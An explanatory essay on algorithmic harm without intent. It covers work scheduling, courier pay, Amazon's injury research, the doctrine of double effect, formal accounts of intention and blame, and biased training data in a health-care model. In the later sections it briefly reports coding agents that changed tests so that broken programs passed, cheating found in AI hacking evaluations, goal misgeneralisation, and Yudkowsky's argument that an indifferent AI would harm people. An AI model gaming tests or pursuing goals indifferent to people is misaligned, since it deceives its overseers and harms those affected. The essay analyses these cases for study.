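The experiment separated these causes by changing the schedules at randomly chosen stores. It covered 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago, 19 of which adopted the new practices, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. These practices included fixed start and end times, and core schedules that gave employees the same shifts each week.

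Employees at these stores rated their sleep quality 6% to 8% better as a result. The evidence of reduced stress, physical symptoms and financial insecurity was mixed. Williams and colleagues suggest that the effects were small because the stores' schedules became only modestly more stable. Gap had also already abolished on-call shifts and increased advance notice throughout the company, which improved schedules at the comparison stores too. The experiment measured only the benefit of going beyond those two changes, so it probably understates the benefit of replacing the old system.

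Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute the better sleep to the new schedules. But employees rated their own sleep and knew their schedules had changed, and 28 stores from one company are a small sample. The experiment also tested a package of practices, so it cannot isolate the effect of any scheduling program. More regular shifts also did not solve the problem of low pay.

The changes also helped the company. Williams and colleagues report that median sales rose by 7%, which brought in $2.9 million over 35 weeks, and that labour productivity rose by 5%. In a later analysis described by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, productivity rose by 5.1%, with sales up 3.3% and labour use down 1.8%. The analysis attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness.

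An optimiser would schedule the courier's 32-minute break because it made deliveries faster. Similarly, it could schedule stable shifts to maximise profit if its model included their effect on sales and effort. If the model based sales only on the number of staff present, it would leave out this benefit, and both the company and its employees would be worse off.

Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer demand accounted for only 30% of the variation in staffing hours. A scheduler who added a term for stability could therefore remove at least some of the variation without leaving the shop short of staff at busy times. The finding also weakens the common defence that shifts have to be unpredictable to match staff to customers.

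### Why waiting can be free for a platform

Dispatch software decides which driver or courier gets each order. If the company pays per delivery, the time workers spend waiting for an order costs it nothing. The occasional couriers in Saleh and colleagues' model are paid this way.

Suppose customers place 60 orders an hour, each order occupies a courier for 20 minutes, and the platform pays £6 per delivery. On average, 20 couriers are busy at any moment. All the others who are logged in are waiting. (These numbers are invented.)

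| Couriers logged in | Share of time spent waiting | Total delivery pay per hour | Average pay per courier per hour | Cost of paying £12 an hour for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | £360 | £14.40 | £60 |
| 40 | 50% | £360 | £9.00 | £240 |

The platform pays couriers £360 an hour in both cases. With 40 logged in, a courier is more likely to be close to each restaurant, so food arrives sooner and fewer orders go unfilled. An objective that counts delivery pay, speed and lost orders therefore favours 40 couriers over 25, although the average courier earns over a third less. If the platform had to pay £12 an hour for waiting time, the 15 extra couriers would cost £180 an hour, or £3 per order, and it would have a reason to limit the number of couriers.

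In November 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that workers it had interviewed in the United States and a dozen other countries described spending 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. If an hour of continuous deliveries pays £18, that much unpaid waiting would reduce average earnings to between £9 and £12.60 an hour. Some workers also said that bonuses, ratings and similar pressures had led them to accept unsafe jobs.

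The workers' accounts are much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. They show that long unpaid waits occur in many countries, but not how long the average wait is or how much of it the software causes. Taxi drivers waited unpaid at ranks long before dispatch software existed. Weak bargaining power is another cause, because workers who could insist on payment for waiting would presumably do so. It allows the platform to leave waiting time unpaid, and the dispatch objective gives the platform little reason to shorten the wait.

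Shorter waits may also require some loss of flexibility. A platform that lets people log in whenever they like cannot control how many are waiting. If it had to pay them all, it would probably limit the number of slots, and some people would no longer be able to work at short notice. Purificato explains that Deliveroo's old booking system calculated how many riders it needed each week and offered a corresponding number of shifts. She also suggests that platforms deliberately keep more riders than they need so that they can replace any who refuse to work. If so, waiting riders are useful to a platform even when it has no orders for them.

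Human Rights Watch wants governments to guarantee pay for waiting time when they put the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law. In the example, this would add waiting time to the optimiser's objective as a cost to minimise, at £60 or £240 an hour.

### Robots and the pace of warehouse work

A warehouse that tracks items per hour measures its workers' output directly, but it measures their physical strain only late and incompletely. A sore shoulder may take months to develop, and it affects the hourly figure only when the worker slows down or goes home.

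Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024), in *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, studied injuries in warehouses that used robots. Their data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020 (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). Robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025).

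Given those percentages, the total number of injuries rises unless severe injuries were previously almost twice as common as non-severe ones. Even if the total rises, workers may be better off with fewer broken bones and more sprains. But a company whose safety target counted only severe injuries would record a clear success and miss the increase in non-severe ones.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of that increase to the faster pace of work at robotic sites. But the study is observational. Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random, so sites with robots may differ from the others in ways that also affect injuries.

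### What Amazon's own researchers found

Amazon has studied the question internally. Its findings became public in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents but refused some of its other requests, so the report's account is incomplete.

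In the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell 40% below its 2019 level. The company had stopped disciplining people for working slowly and had temporarily allowed unlimited unpaid leave. A team called Project Soteria tried to find out which of 42 factors had caused the fall, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

The team found that injuries rose with customer demand, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury. Not all of these results show causation, because many things changed at once that spring and a developing injury may slow a worker enough to bring a warning.

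The Project Soteria team recommended continuing the pause in discipline and testing more flexible leave. Senior managers refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries without slowing the work. The team then changed its calculation to look for the fastest pace that would keep "injury likelihood below certain threshold levels".

That calculation treats injury as a constraint and output as the objective, so reducing injuries below the threshold does not improve the result. For one type of picking job (taking items from shelves for orders), the team calculated that the pace could rise from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries. This would have required full staffing and over 600% more unpaid leave, among other changes. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

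When Amazon restarted warnings for slow work in October 2020, it applied them to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but it later returned to 5%. As with Deliveroo's booking groups, the cutoff is relative, so someone is always in the slowest 5%, even if everyone speeds up. At least in October 2020, though, Amazon warned only those who were also working at less than half the expected rate.

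A 2021 trial suggests that reducing strain need not reduce output for long. Pickers at a warehouse in Washington state spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job, and musculoskeletal injuries, which affect muscles, joints and tendons, fell by 50%. The average pace dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it had risen above its starting level. The evidence is thin because the trial covered one site for three months, but it did change people's work and measure injuries afterwards. Amazon says it has introduced some form of job rotation, though the committee could not establish whether this came from the trial.

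### The dispute over speed

In 2022 Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to examine Soteria's work. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people were both slower and more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty".

That pattern can occur even if speed is harmful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fit, experienced worker has 2 injuries per 10,000 shifts at 250 items an hour and 3 at 300, while a worker with a sore back has 4 at 100 and 5 at 150. The faster worker is safer at either pace, but speeding up increases the risk for both. To measure the effect of pace, researchers have to observe the same people, or comparable groups, working at different speeds.

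Core AI could not do this because its data did not follow individuals over time. It acknowledged that some people might have slowed down because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the pace managers demanded, and noted that a high target might make people rush and injure themselves. Its criticism of Soteria may be justified, but its own comparison does not show that a faster pace is safe.

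Another study, Project Elderwand, concluded that pickers in robotic warehouses should handle at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their lower backs. Pickers averaged 2,398, and some sites exceeded 3,000. The researchers proposed software that would stop assigning items to anyone working too fast and require a break.

Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. The limit would cut the average number of picks by exactly the same percentage, so the researchers may simply have assumed that risk falls in proportion. They also estimated that each additional 100 items raises the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that going from 2,398 to 1,940 would reduce it by only about 3% to 4%. The benefit is therefore very uncertain. The effect on staffing is easier to calculate. Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts to handle the same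 number of items, unless workers became faster between breaks.

Amazon ran a small preliminary trial but did not adopt the limit, and it describes the intervention as ineffective. The Senate HELP Committee quotes testimony that the software could not enforce the limit, and according to the project's own plan, the trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries. The trial may show that this software did not work, but it did not test whether fewer repetitions protect workers' backs.

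In its reply to the committee, Amazon calls Soteria's analysis flawed and says the company never used it. It also says its expectations reflect what most workers at a site already achieve. Between 2019 and 2023, its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% and its rate of injuries that caused time off work fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster. Amazon argues that these rates should have risen if speed caused injuries.

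The improvement matters, but the argument does not follow from it. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and reducing the number of steps, not to pushing people harder. Delivery speed is therefore a poor measure of how fast workers pick items from shelves. Changes such as the adjustable workstations Amazon mentions could also have made the work safer, even if a faster pace remained harmful.

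How Amazon's injury record compares with that of other companies depends on which companies are included. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon compares its large warehouses only with those of employers with more than 1,000 staff, and says its sites in that comparison have 1,400 employees on average. Neither comparison isolates the effect of pace on injuries.

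Amazon also won a case in Washington state, where the labour regulator had accused it of exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge ruled that the regulator had not proved that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. This is the most serious evidence against the committee's conclusion, because the judge heard witnesses from both sides, including criticism of Soteria. Still, the regulator's failure to prove a hazard at particular sites does not prove that pace is harmless elsewhere.

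The committee also relied on accounts from nearly 500 workers, and interviewed 135 people. Amazon objects that this is a tiny share of its workforce and that it cannot check anonymous stories. Fortune (2023) reports that Amazon made a similar objection to an academic survey that recruited workers through social media, calling it "not a 'study'". People with injuries may well be more likely to respond to such appeals, so neither source can establish how common injuries are. The interviews are more useful for explaining how pace might cause injuries. Several workers said that fear of discipline made them move faster and less safely, which was also Soteria's explanation for the higher risk after a warning. That fear depends partly on how easily a worker could find another job, which no measure of items per hour includes.

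## How omission differs from intended harm

Two hypothetical delivery platforms rank riders by points and let those with the most points book shifts first. Platform A deducts five points from anyone who joins a strike, because its managers want fewer strikes. Platform B deducts five points for any missed shift, because its managers want to give shifts to riders who will turn up. If all riders start with equal points, twenty on each platform miss their Friday shifts to strike, and nobody else is absent, the two rankings are identical. On both platforms, the twenty strikers find fewer shifts to book the next week.

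The rankings would differ on other days. A rider who misses a session with flu loses points on Platform B but not on Platform A, so a few weeks of records would be enough to tell the two rules apart, but not to show why the managers chose them. A manager who wanted to punish strikers might well pick Platform B's rule because it doesn't mention strikes.

### Whether the plan needs the harm

One way to separate the platforms is to ask whether each plan would still have worked without the harm. Suppose a computer fault gives all the strikers their points back. Platform A's managers have failed, and they will look for another way to penalise striking. Platform B's managers still have a ranking that puts unreliable riders last. The ranking may even be slightly better, since missing work for a strike is weak evidence of whether someone will turn up on an ordinary Friday.

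The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) applies this test to two killings in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram steers away from five men on one track towards one man on another. A judge has an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. The judge intends the death as a means, while the driver only foresees it. If the man on the track clings to the tunnel wall and survives, the driver does not get out and kill him with a crowbar. If the innocent man proves hard to hang, the judge has to see that he dies some other way.

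According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence and lists four traditional conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad. Plausible versions also require the agent to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives.

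Platform A fails the second and third conditions. Platform B seems to meet them, but its managers would still have to show that reliable deliveries justify the strikers' losses and that they had considered an exemption for strikes. Having foreseen a harm without intending it can be a very weak excuse. Foot describes merchants who sell cooking oil that they know is poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. She counts both groups as murderers, even though only the gravediggers want anyone to die.

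Platform B's position is also less secure than it looks. If its managers rely on the deduction to frighten riders into turning up, lost shifts are a means after all, because the threat works only if absent riders lose work. It wouldn't help the managers to reply that they intend absent riders, not strikers, to lose shifts, because when the absent riders are the strikers, these are two descriptions of the same loss. Foot ridicules a similar reply from potholers who dynamite a fat man blocking the mouth of a cave and say they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him.

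Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution. McMahan (1994) notes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if what an agent intends as a means is described narrowly enough. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids this problem with a version that counts against any choice involving a direct intention to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. By that standard, Platform B needs a stronger justification for using lost shifts as a deterrent than for using attendance only to predict who will turn up.

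### The test with numbers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn the test into a definition of intention. They suppose that the outcome of an action will happen whatever the agent does. If some alternative action then becomes at least as good for the agent, the outcome was part of the reason for acting, and the agent intended to affect it. When several outcomes matter, the definition uses the smallest set that would remove the reason to act if those outcomes were guaranteed, which excludes by-products.

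Suppose that running either score costs 1 unit, and that Platform A's managers value the strikers' loss of shifts at 10. Running the score is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to them, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the strikers were going to lose their shifts anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and running the score would still be worth 9, so the managers would have no reason to run it. They therefore intended the loss, because causing it was their only reason to run the score.

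Platform B's managers value reliably filled sessions at 10 and the strikers' loss at 0, so the score is again worth 9. Doing nothing would still be worth 0 if the strikers were going to lose shifts anyway, but it would be worth 10 if the sessions were going to be filled anyway. The managers intended to fill the sessions and did not intend the strikers' loss.

The definition is most useful when motives are mixed. Suppose Platform B's managers also welcome weaker strikes and value the strikers' loss at 5, which makes the score worth 14. They can truthfully say that they would have introduced the score even if it had no effect on strikers, since it would still have been worth 9. Under a simple version of the test, they would not count as intending the loss. But doing nothing is worth only 10 if the sessions are guaranteed, and only 5 if the strikers' loss is guaranteed. The managers lose their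 reason for the score only if both are guaranteed, which makes doing nothing worth 15, so they intended both outcomes. If they had valued the strikers' loss at only 0.5, guaranteeing the sessions would have been enough (10 against 9.5), and the loss would have been a welcome by-product.

The result also depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who could save two people by ruining his new shoes, but instead saves a third person and keeps the shoes clean. He intended to save a life if his choice is compared with doing nothing, and also to protect his shoes if it is compared with saving the two. Platform B could similarly keep the score but ignore absences during strikes, at an extra cost of 0.3 for checking. Compared with that option, managers who do not care about strikers intended to save 0.3. The strikers' loss is still unintended, but the comparison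 shows that the managers put this saving ahead of preventing it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the 2018 definition can imply that an agent intends something it cannot influence. In their example, a video recommender is rewarded for viewing time. Its best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, and the 2018 definition counts that lucky outcome as intended. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent's decision causes it, according to the agent's own model of the world.

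One proposed test of whether a system intends an outcome is to guarantee that outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. Observers can use this test without knowing the system's goals. In one experiment, researchers put a coin directly in front of a game-playing agent that had been trained to collect coins. The agent kept heading for the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that researchers can study a planning system's intentions in this functional sense without settling whether the system is conscious.

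Neither platform's software would count as having an intention under the test, because a fixed deduction stays the same whatever outcome one guarantees. The intentions in the example belong to the managers. The software could have something like an aim only if it chose the size of the deduction.

### From the decision to the objective

Suppose, then, that each platform has an optimiser that sets the deduction. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to examine such a system with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a way of improving its score. This is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision, through the variable, to the objective. On Platform A there is one:

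deduction → strikers' shifts → later strikes → objective

If Platform B uses attendance only to predict who will turn up, its diagram has two branches:

deduction → order of booking → filled sessions → objective

deduction → strikers' shifts

The second branch stops before it reaches the objective, so the optimiser has no incentive to reduce strikers' shifts. It may reduce them anyway, but only as a side effect, and Everitt and colleagues expressly exclude side effects from their definition.

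However, the diagram has to include every real effect, and Platform B's may be missing some arrows. Its riders may avoid striking for fear of losing future work, as the union official said of Deliveroo's riders. If so, giving strikers fewer shifts leads to fewer strikes and therefore more filled sessions, which the objective counts. The strikers' loss is then on a path to the objective. An optimiser that compares one week's bookings would probably miss this effect, but one that tunes the deduction on a year of attendance could increase the deduction partly because doing so discourages strikes. This could happen even though nobody wrote strikes into the objective or wished the strikers any harm. Whether a harm is a side effect or a means can therefore depend on both what the designers wrote and how people react to the harm. The diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible, not how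 strong it is.

Everitt and colleagues ask separately whether a decision responds to some fact about a person. In their example, a university's grade predictor responds to applicants' race through their high school, although race is not an input. Going on strike likewise indirectly affects a rider's score on Platform B. Both platforms therefore treat a rider differently for having gone on strike, even though only Platform A's objective was written to discourage it.

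### Indifference

The best-known argument about harm without ill will concerns far more powerful systems. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers an AI that can rearrange matter on a vast scale to pursue a target. If the target ignores what happens to people, the AI has no reason to spare them. It neither hates nor loves them, but they are "made of atoms which it can use for something else", a line quoted in *But why would the AI kill us*. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares this to builders who destroy ant colonies without hating ants.

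In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky restated the point in economic terms, saying that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost. The courier's rest had one too, of an eighth of a delivery per minute. In both cases an optimiser takes something because it is useful for meeting an objective that does not include the loss. Looking for hostility would therefore be a poor test of whether either system was safe.

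The platform case supports only that part of the argument. It provides no evidence that an AI could gain the power Yudkowsky describes, and the worst a platform can do to strikers is withhold work.

Indifference also differs from accidental harm. An AI that takes people apart for their atoms is using them as a means, and their deaths are as closely tied to that use as the fat man's death was to the explosion. If Platform B's only objective is to predict attendance, it has no such use for strikers and would do just as well if they had never signed up. Foot's merchants were indifferent too, but she did not think this made them less guilty than the gravediggers.

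### Grades of fault in law

In European law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. If the law protects strikers, Platform A discriminates directly. Platform B's rule applies to everyone, so the charge would be indirect discrimination, which the Bologna court found in Deliveroo's booking system. A company can defend such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This test is close to the doctrine of double effect, which also requires that the good be important enough and that there be no less harmful way to achieve it.

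Some legislatures do not treat indirect discrimination as wrong in itself. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans the use of AI with intent to discriminate against protected groups. DCI Consulting's *Texas Passes AI Governance Law* reports that a disparate impact, the American term for a rule's unequal effect on a protected group, is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The Act's list of protected characteristics includes disability but not striking. A platform in Texas would therefore break this law if it deducted points from riders for being disabled. But if it deducted points for every absence, and disabled riders fell in the ranking as a result, that effect alone would not break the Act, though other laws might still apply.

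Legal fault depends more on what people knew or should have known. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the elements of negligence in the United Kingdom: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm and loss. Negligence does not require intent, but the harm must have been foreseeable. Foreseeability is difficult to show when an AI agent makes hundreds of decisions after one prompt, though it should become easier as the typical harms are more widely known.

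Recklessness is more serious than negligence. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from proper conduct. A developer is negligent if they train a diagnostic system mainly on patients from one demographic group and fail to set up the checks that would reveal its flaws. Wilful blindness is another category, which covers people who deliberately avoid finding out about a risk.

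None of these grades of fault requires anyone to want the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a system told to "maximize user engagement at all costs", which foreseeably leads to harmful or addictive content. Giving that instruction may indicate recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent. Platform B's case also falls within that range. A negligence claim for lost shifts would probably fail in an English court, because negligence law there rarely compensates purely financial loss, but the grades still help describe how much Platform B's managers were at fault.

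### The dispute over omission

Some critics deny that such omissions are innocent. Pulignano and Marà (2021), in *Food-delivery riders, algorithms and autonomy*, welcomed the Bologna ruling for treating Deliveroo's failure to consider riders' reasons as a conscious choice. Whoever designs a score decides what to leave out as well as what to include, and when an omission saves money, the company has a motive not to examine it closely.

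Foot helps the critics by distinguishing omitting to act from allowing something to happen, which people tend to treat as the same. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Platform B's designers left a term out of a formula, but the harm came from the company using that formula every week to take shifts away from strikers.

The opposing argument is that foresight is limited and every design leaves things out. McCarthy's boat could fail to cross the river for endless reasons, and no designer can have considered and decided on each of them. Platform B's managers can also argue that to excuse strikers individually, they would have to record who went on strike, which is the information Platform A uses to punish them. Platform B could avoid keeping names by ignoring all absences during an announced strike, but it would then also excuse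 riders who were absent for other reasons.

Both arguments have merit, but the word "intentional" makes them harder to compare. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, a bias known as the Knobe effect after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that human participants gave harmful side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62, compared with 4.47 for good ones. Fine-tuned language models also showed the bias, more strongly than they did before fine-tuning, so asking a chatbot is not a neutral way to settle the matter. Someone who accuses Platform B of intending to punish strikers may be expressing deserved condemnation of the managers without any evidence about their reasons.

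### What changes once somebody complains

It helps to ask what the managers knew, and when. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. Relative to one alternative, with p at least as large as q, an agent's degree of blame for an outcome is

blame = (p − q) × (N − c) / N,

where p is the chance that the agent's action leads to the outcome, q is the chance under the alternative, and c is the alternative's extra cost, or zero if it costs no more. N sets how far cost counts as an excuse, and a larger N makes it count for less. The chances need not be the ones the agent believed in. For example, if a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and the patient dies, one should use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them.

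Take the strike exemption as Platform B's alternative, with its extra cost of 0.3, and set N at 3, so that the cost reduces the blame by a tenth. Before any strike has taken place, a careful manager might see a 2% chance that the score will cost strikers their shifts, and no chance with the exemption. The blame is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Then there is a strike, and the union sends the managers records of the lost shifts. A careful manager would now put the chance of it happening again at perhaps 90%, or 10% with the exemption, and the blame for keeping the score rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. (All these figures are invented.)

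| Situation | Degree of blame | Loss intended? | Nearest grade of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the gap | 0.018 | No | None, or negligence if the managers should have checked |
| The union reported it and the managers kept it | 0.72 | No | Recklessness, or wilful blindness if they refused to look at the records |
| The managers wanted it | 0.72 | Yes | Intent |

A complaint can therefore multiply the blame by forty without changing the formula or what anyone intended. The *Johnson* case raised the question of whether refusing to fix a known gap amounts to intending its effects. On this definition, it does only if those effects are among the reasons for refusing. British officials gave the expense of rebuilding their software as a reason, and expense can be a real excuse. For example, if the exemption cost Platform B 1.5 units instead of 0.3, the blame would fall from 0.72 to 0.4.

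The last two situations have the same degree of blame because the formula leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat as a further component of moral responsibility. It is also becoming harder for a company to claim that it is in the first situation, because the Bologna ruling has been public since the end of 2020. A company that introduced Platform B's score today would be like the doctor who had not read the warnings.

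Managers may keep a gap to save money or because they want strikers to lose shifts. A union could try to find out which by offering to pay for the exemption. Managers who had refused only because of the expense would no longer have a reason to, while those who wanted strikers to lose shifts would need another excuse.

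## How omission differs from behaviour a system has learned

A third delivery platform, Platform C, also gives strikers worse shifts, although neither its managers nor its programmers chose to. Its booking order comes from a model trained on five years of managers' ratings, together with each rider's zone, attendance and delivery times. Managers in those years resented strikes and, on average, rated strikers five points lower than other riders with the same record. The model learned to predict the ratings accurately, including the five-point difference. After a strike, strikers therefore drop in the booking order much as they do on Platform A, which penalises strikes on purpose, and on Platform B, which penalises every missed shift.

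The managers who gave the ratings may have since left the company. Their successors may have nothing against strikes. They could read every line of the program without finding a deduction for strikes, because the model stores what it learned as unlabelled numbers.

### Which repair works

Platform B's programmers need to add only one term to its formula, so that the score ignores absences during announced strikes and strikers keep their place in the booking order. The same term would not protect strikers on Platform A for long, since managers who want fewer strikes could deduct points for something else that strikers tend to do. The harm on Platform A stops only when someone replaces the managers or takes the decision away from them. New managers at Platform C would go on using the old model, so its engineers have to change the data or the training.

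When people dispute the source of a harm, they can test which change removes it. Adding a term to the objective corrects an omission, changing the data or the training corrects a learned pattern, and changing the people in charge corrects an intention.

Deleting the relevant data and retraining often fails to remove a learned pattern. Suppose Platform C's engineers delete strike-day absences from the data and retrain the model on the same ratings, in which each striker's score is 5 points lower because of the strikes. Suppose 60% of riders in the city centre joined the strikes, compared with 20% in the suburbs, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The strikes have then lowered the average rating by 3 points in the centre (0.6 × 5) and 1 point in the suburbs (0.2 × 5). The model no longer has a record of who went on strike, but it still has each rider's zone, and it predicts the ratings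 best by scoring everyone in the centre 2 points lower than riders in the suburbs, including the 40% who worked through every strike. If the engineers instead add 5 points to the strikers' old ratings before retraining, the difference between the zones disappears.

The engineers could also leave the model unchanged and add five points to every striker's score afterwards. This would be a new term, like Platform B's, and it would work in the example because the deduction is the same for every striker. But a real model with many inputs might deduct two points from one striker and nine from another, and the engineers would not know how much to add back to each score.

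The test identifies what keeps a harm going, which may differ from what started it. Platform C's raters wanted to punish strikers, and the model still applies their policy after the raters have gone.

### Biased data, wrong goals and flawed scores

Platform C's problem is data bias, a slant in the training examples that the model reproduces. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives policing as an example. Models that predict crime learn from recorded crime, and the records partly reflect how closely the police watch each group. If two districts have the same number of drug offences, but the police detect 60% of them in one and 30% in the other, a model that predicts the records perfectly will forecast twice as much crime in the first district. The paper also mentions hiring software that closely resembles Platform C. The software predicts supervisors'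 ratings, which carry racial and gender bias.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the data and the score are sound. The system learns a different goal from the intended one, and nobody notices because both goals lead to the same behaviour during training. The game-playing agent mentioned earlier is a well-known example. Its designers rewarded it for getting a coin, but the coin lay at the far end of every training level, so the agent learned to head for the far end instead. The difference became visible only when researchers moved the coin and the agent ran past it.

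Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports, several of which describe coding agents that were supposed to fix a faulty program but changed its tests instead, so that the program passed without working. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses the term both for a system that learns in training to exploit a badly specified reward and for an agent already in use that satisfies the literal wording of a request in a way the user would not have accepted. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

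One can tell goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking by checking how the original score would rate the unwanted behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing for it, so the score was right and the agent learned the wrong goal. A coding agent that rewrites the tests earns full marks, so the score was wrong. A model trained on biased data also earns full marks, but for copying what people did rather than for finding a shortcut.

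The repairs differ accordingly. Engineers can put the coin in different places during training, move the tests to where the agent cannot edit them, or correct the ratings. Reward hacking overlaps with omission, because the flaw in the score is often something its designers left out. The boat that circled for points exploited a reward that did not include finishing the race. Adding a term for finishing would fix the reward, but a boat that had already learned to circle would keep circling until somebody retrained it.

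### A model that predicted the wrong thing accurately

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health-care model that combines an omission with learned behaviour. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

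The researchers obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used tool for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme. The rest of the top 45% were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

The model used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted these costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the software only against its own objective would have found very little bias.

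But the programme was for people with the greatest need for care, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The two findings fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' biases. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate Black patients' needs.

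To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They compared the White patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is better as a measure of the disparity than as a prediction of what new software would achieve. The simulation used patients' race and their actual illnesses, whereas working software has to predict illness in advance and would normally exclude race. The researchers also trained three models that had these realistic limits and differed only in what they predicted.

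| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The group then accounted for about 40% more of the hospital's active chronic illness and about a quarter less of its spending. A hospital trying to find sick patients would not object to that change, though one mainly looking for expensive patients reasonably might.

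Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients from each band of scores at random, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but had the model predict an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

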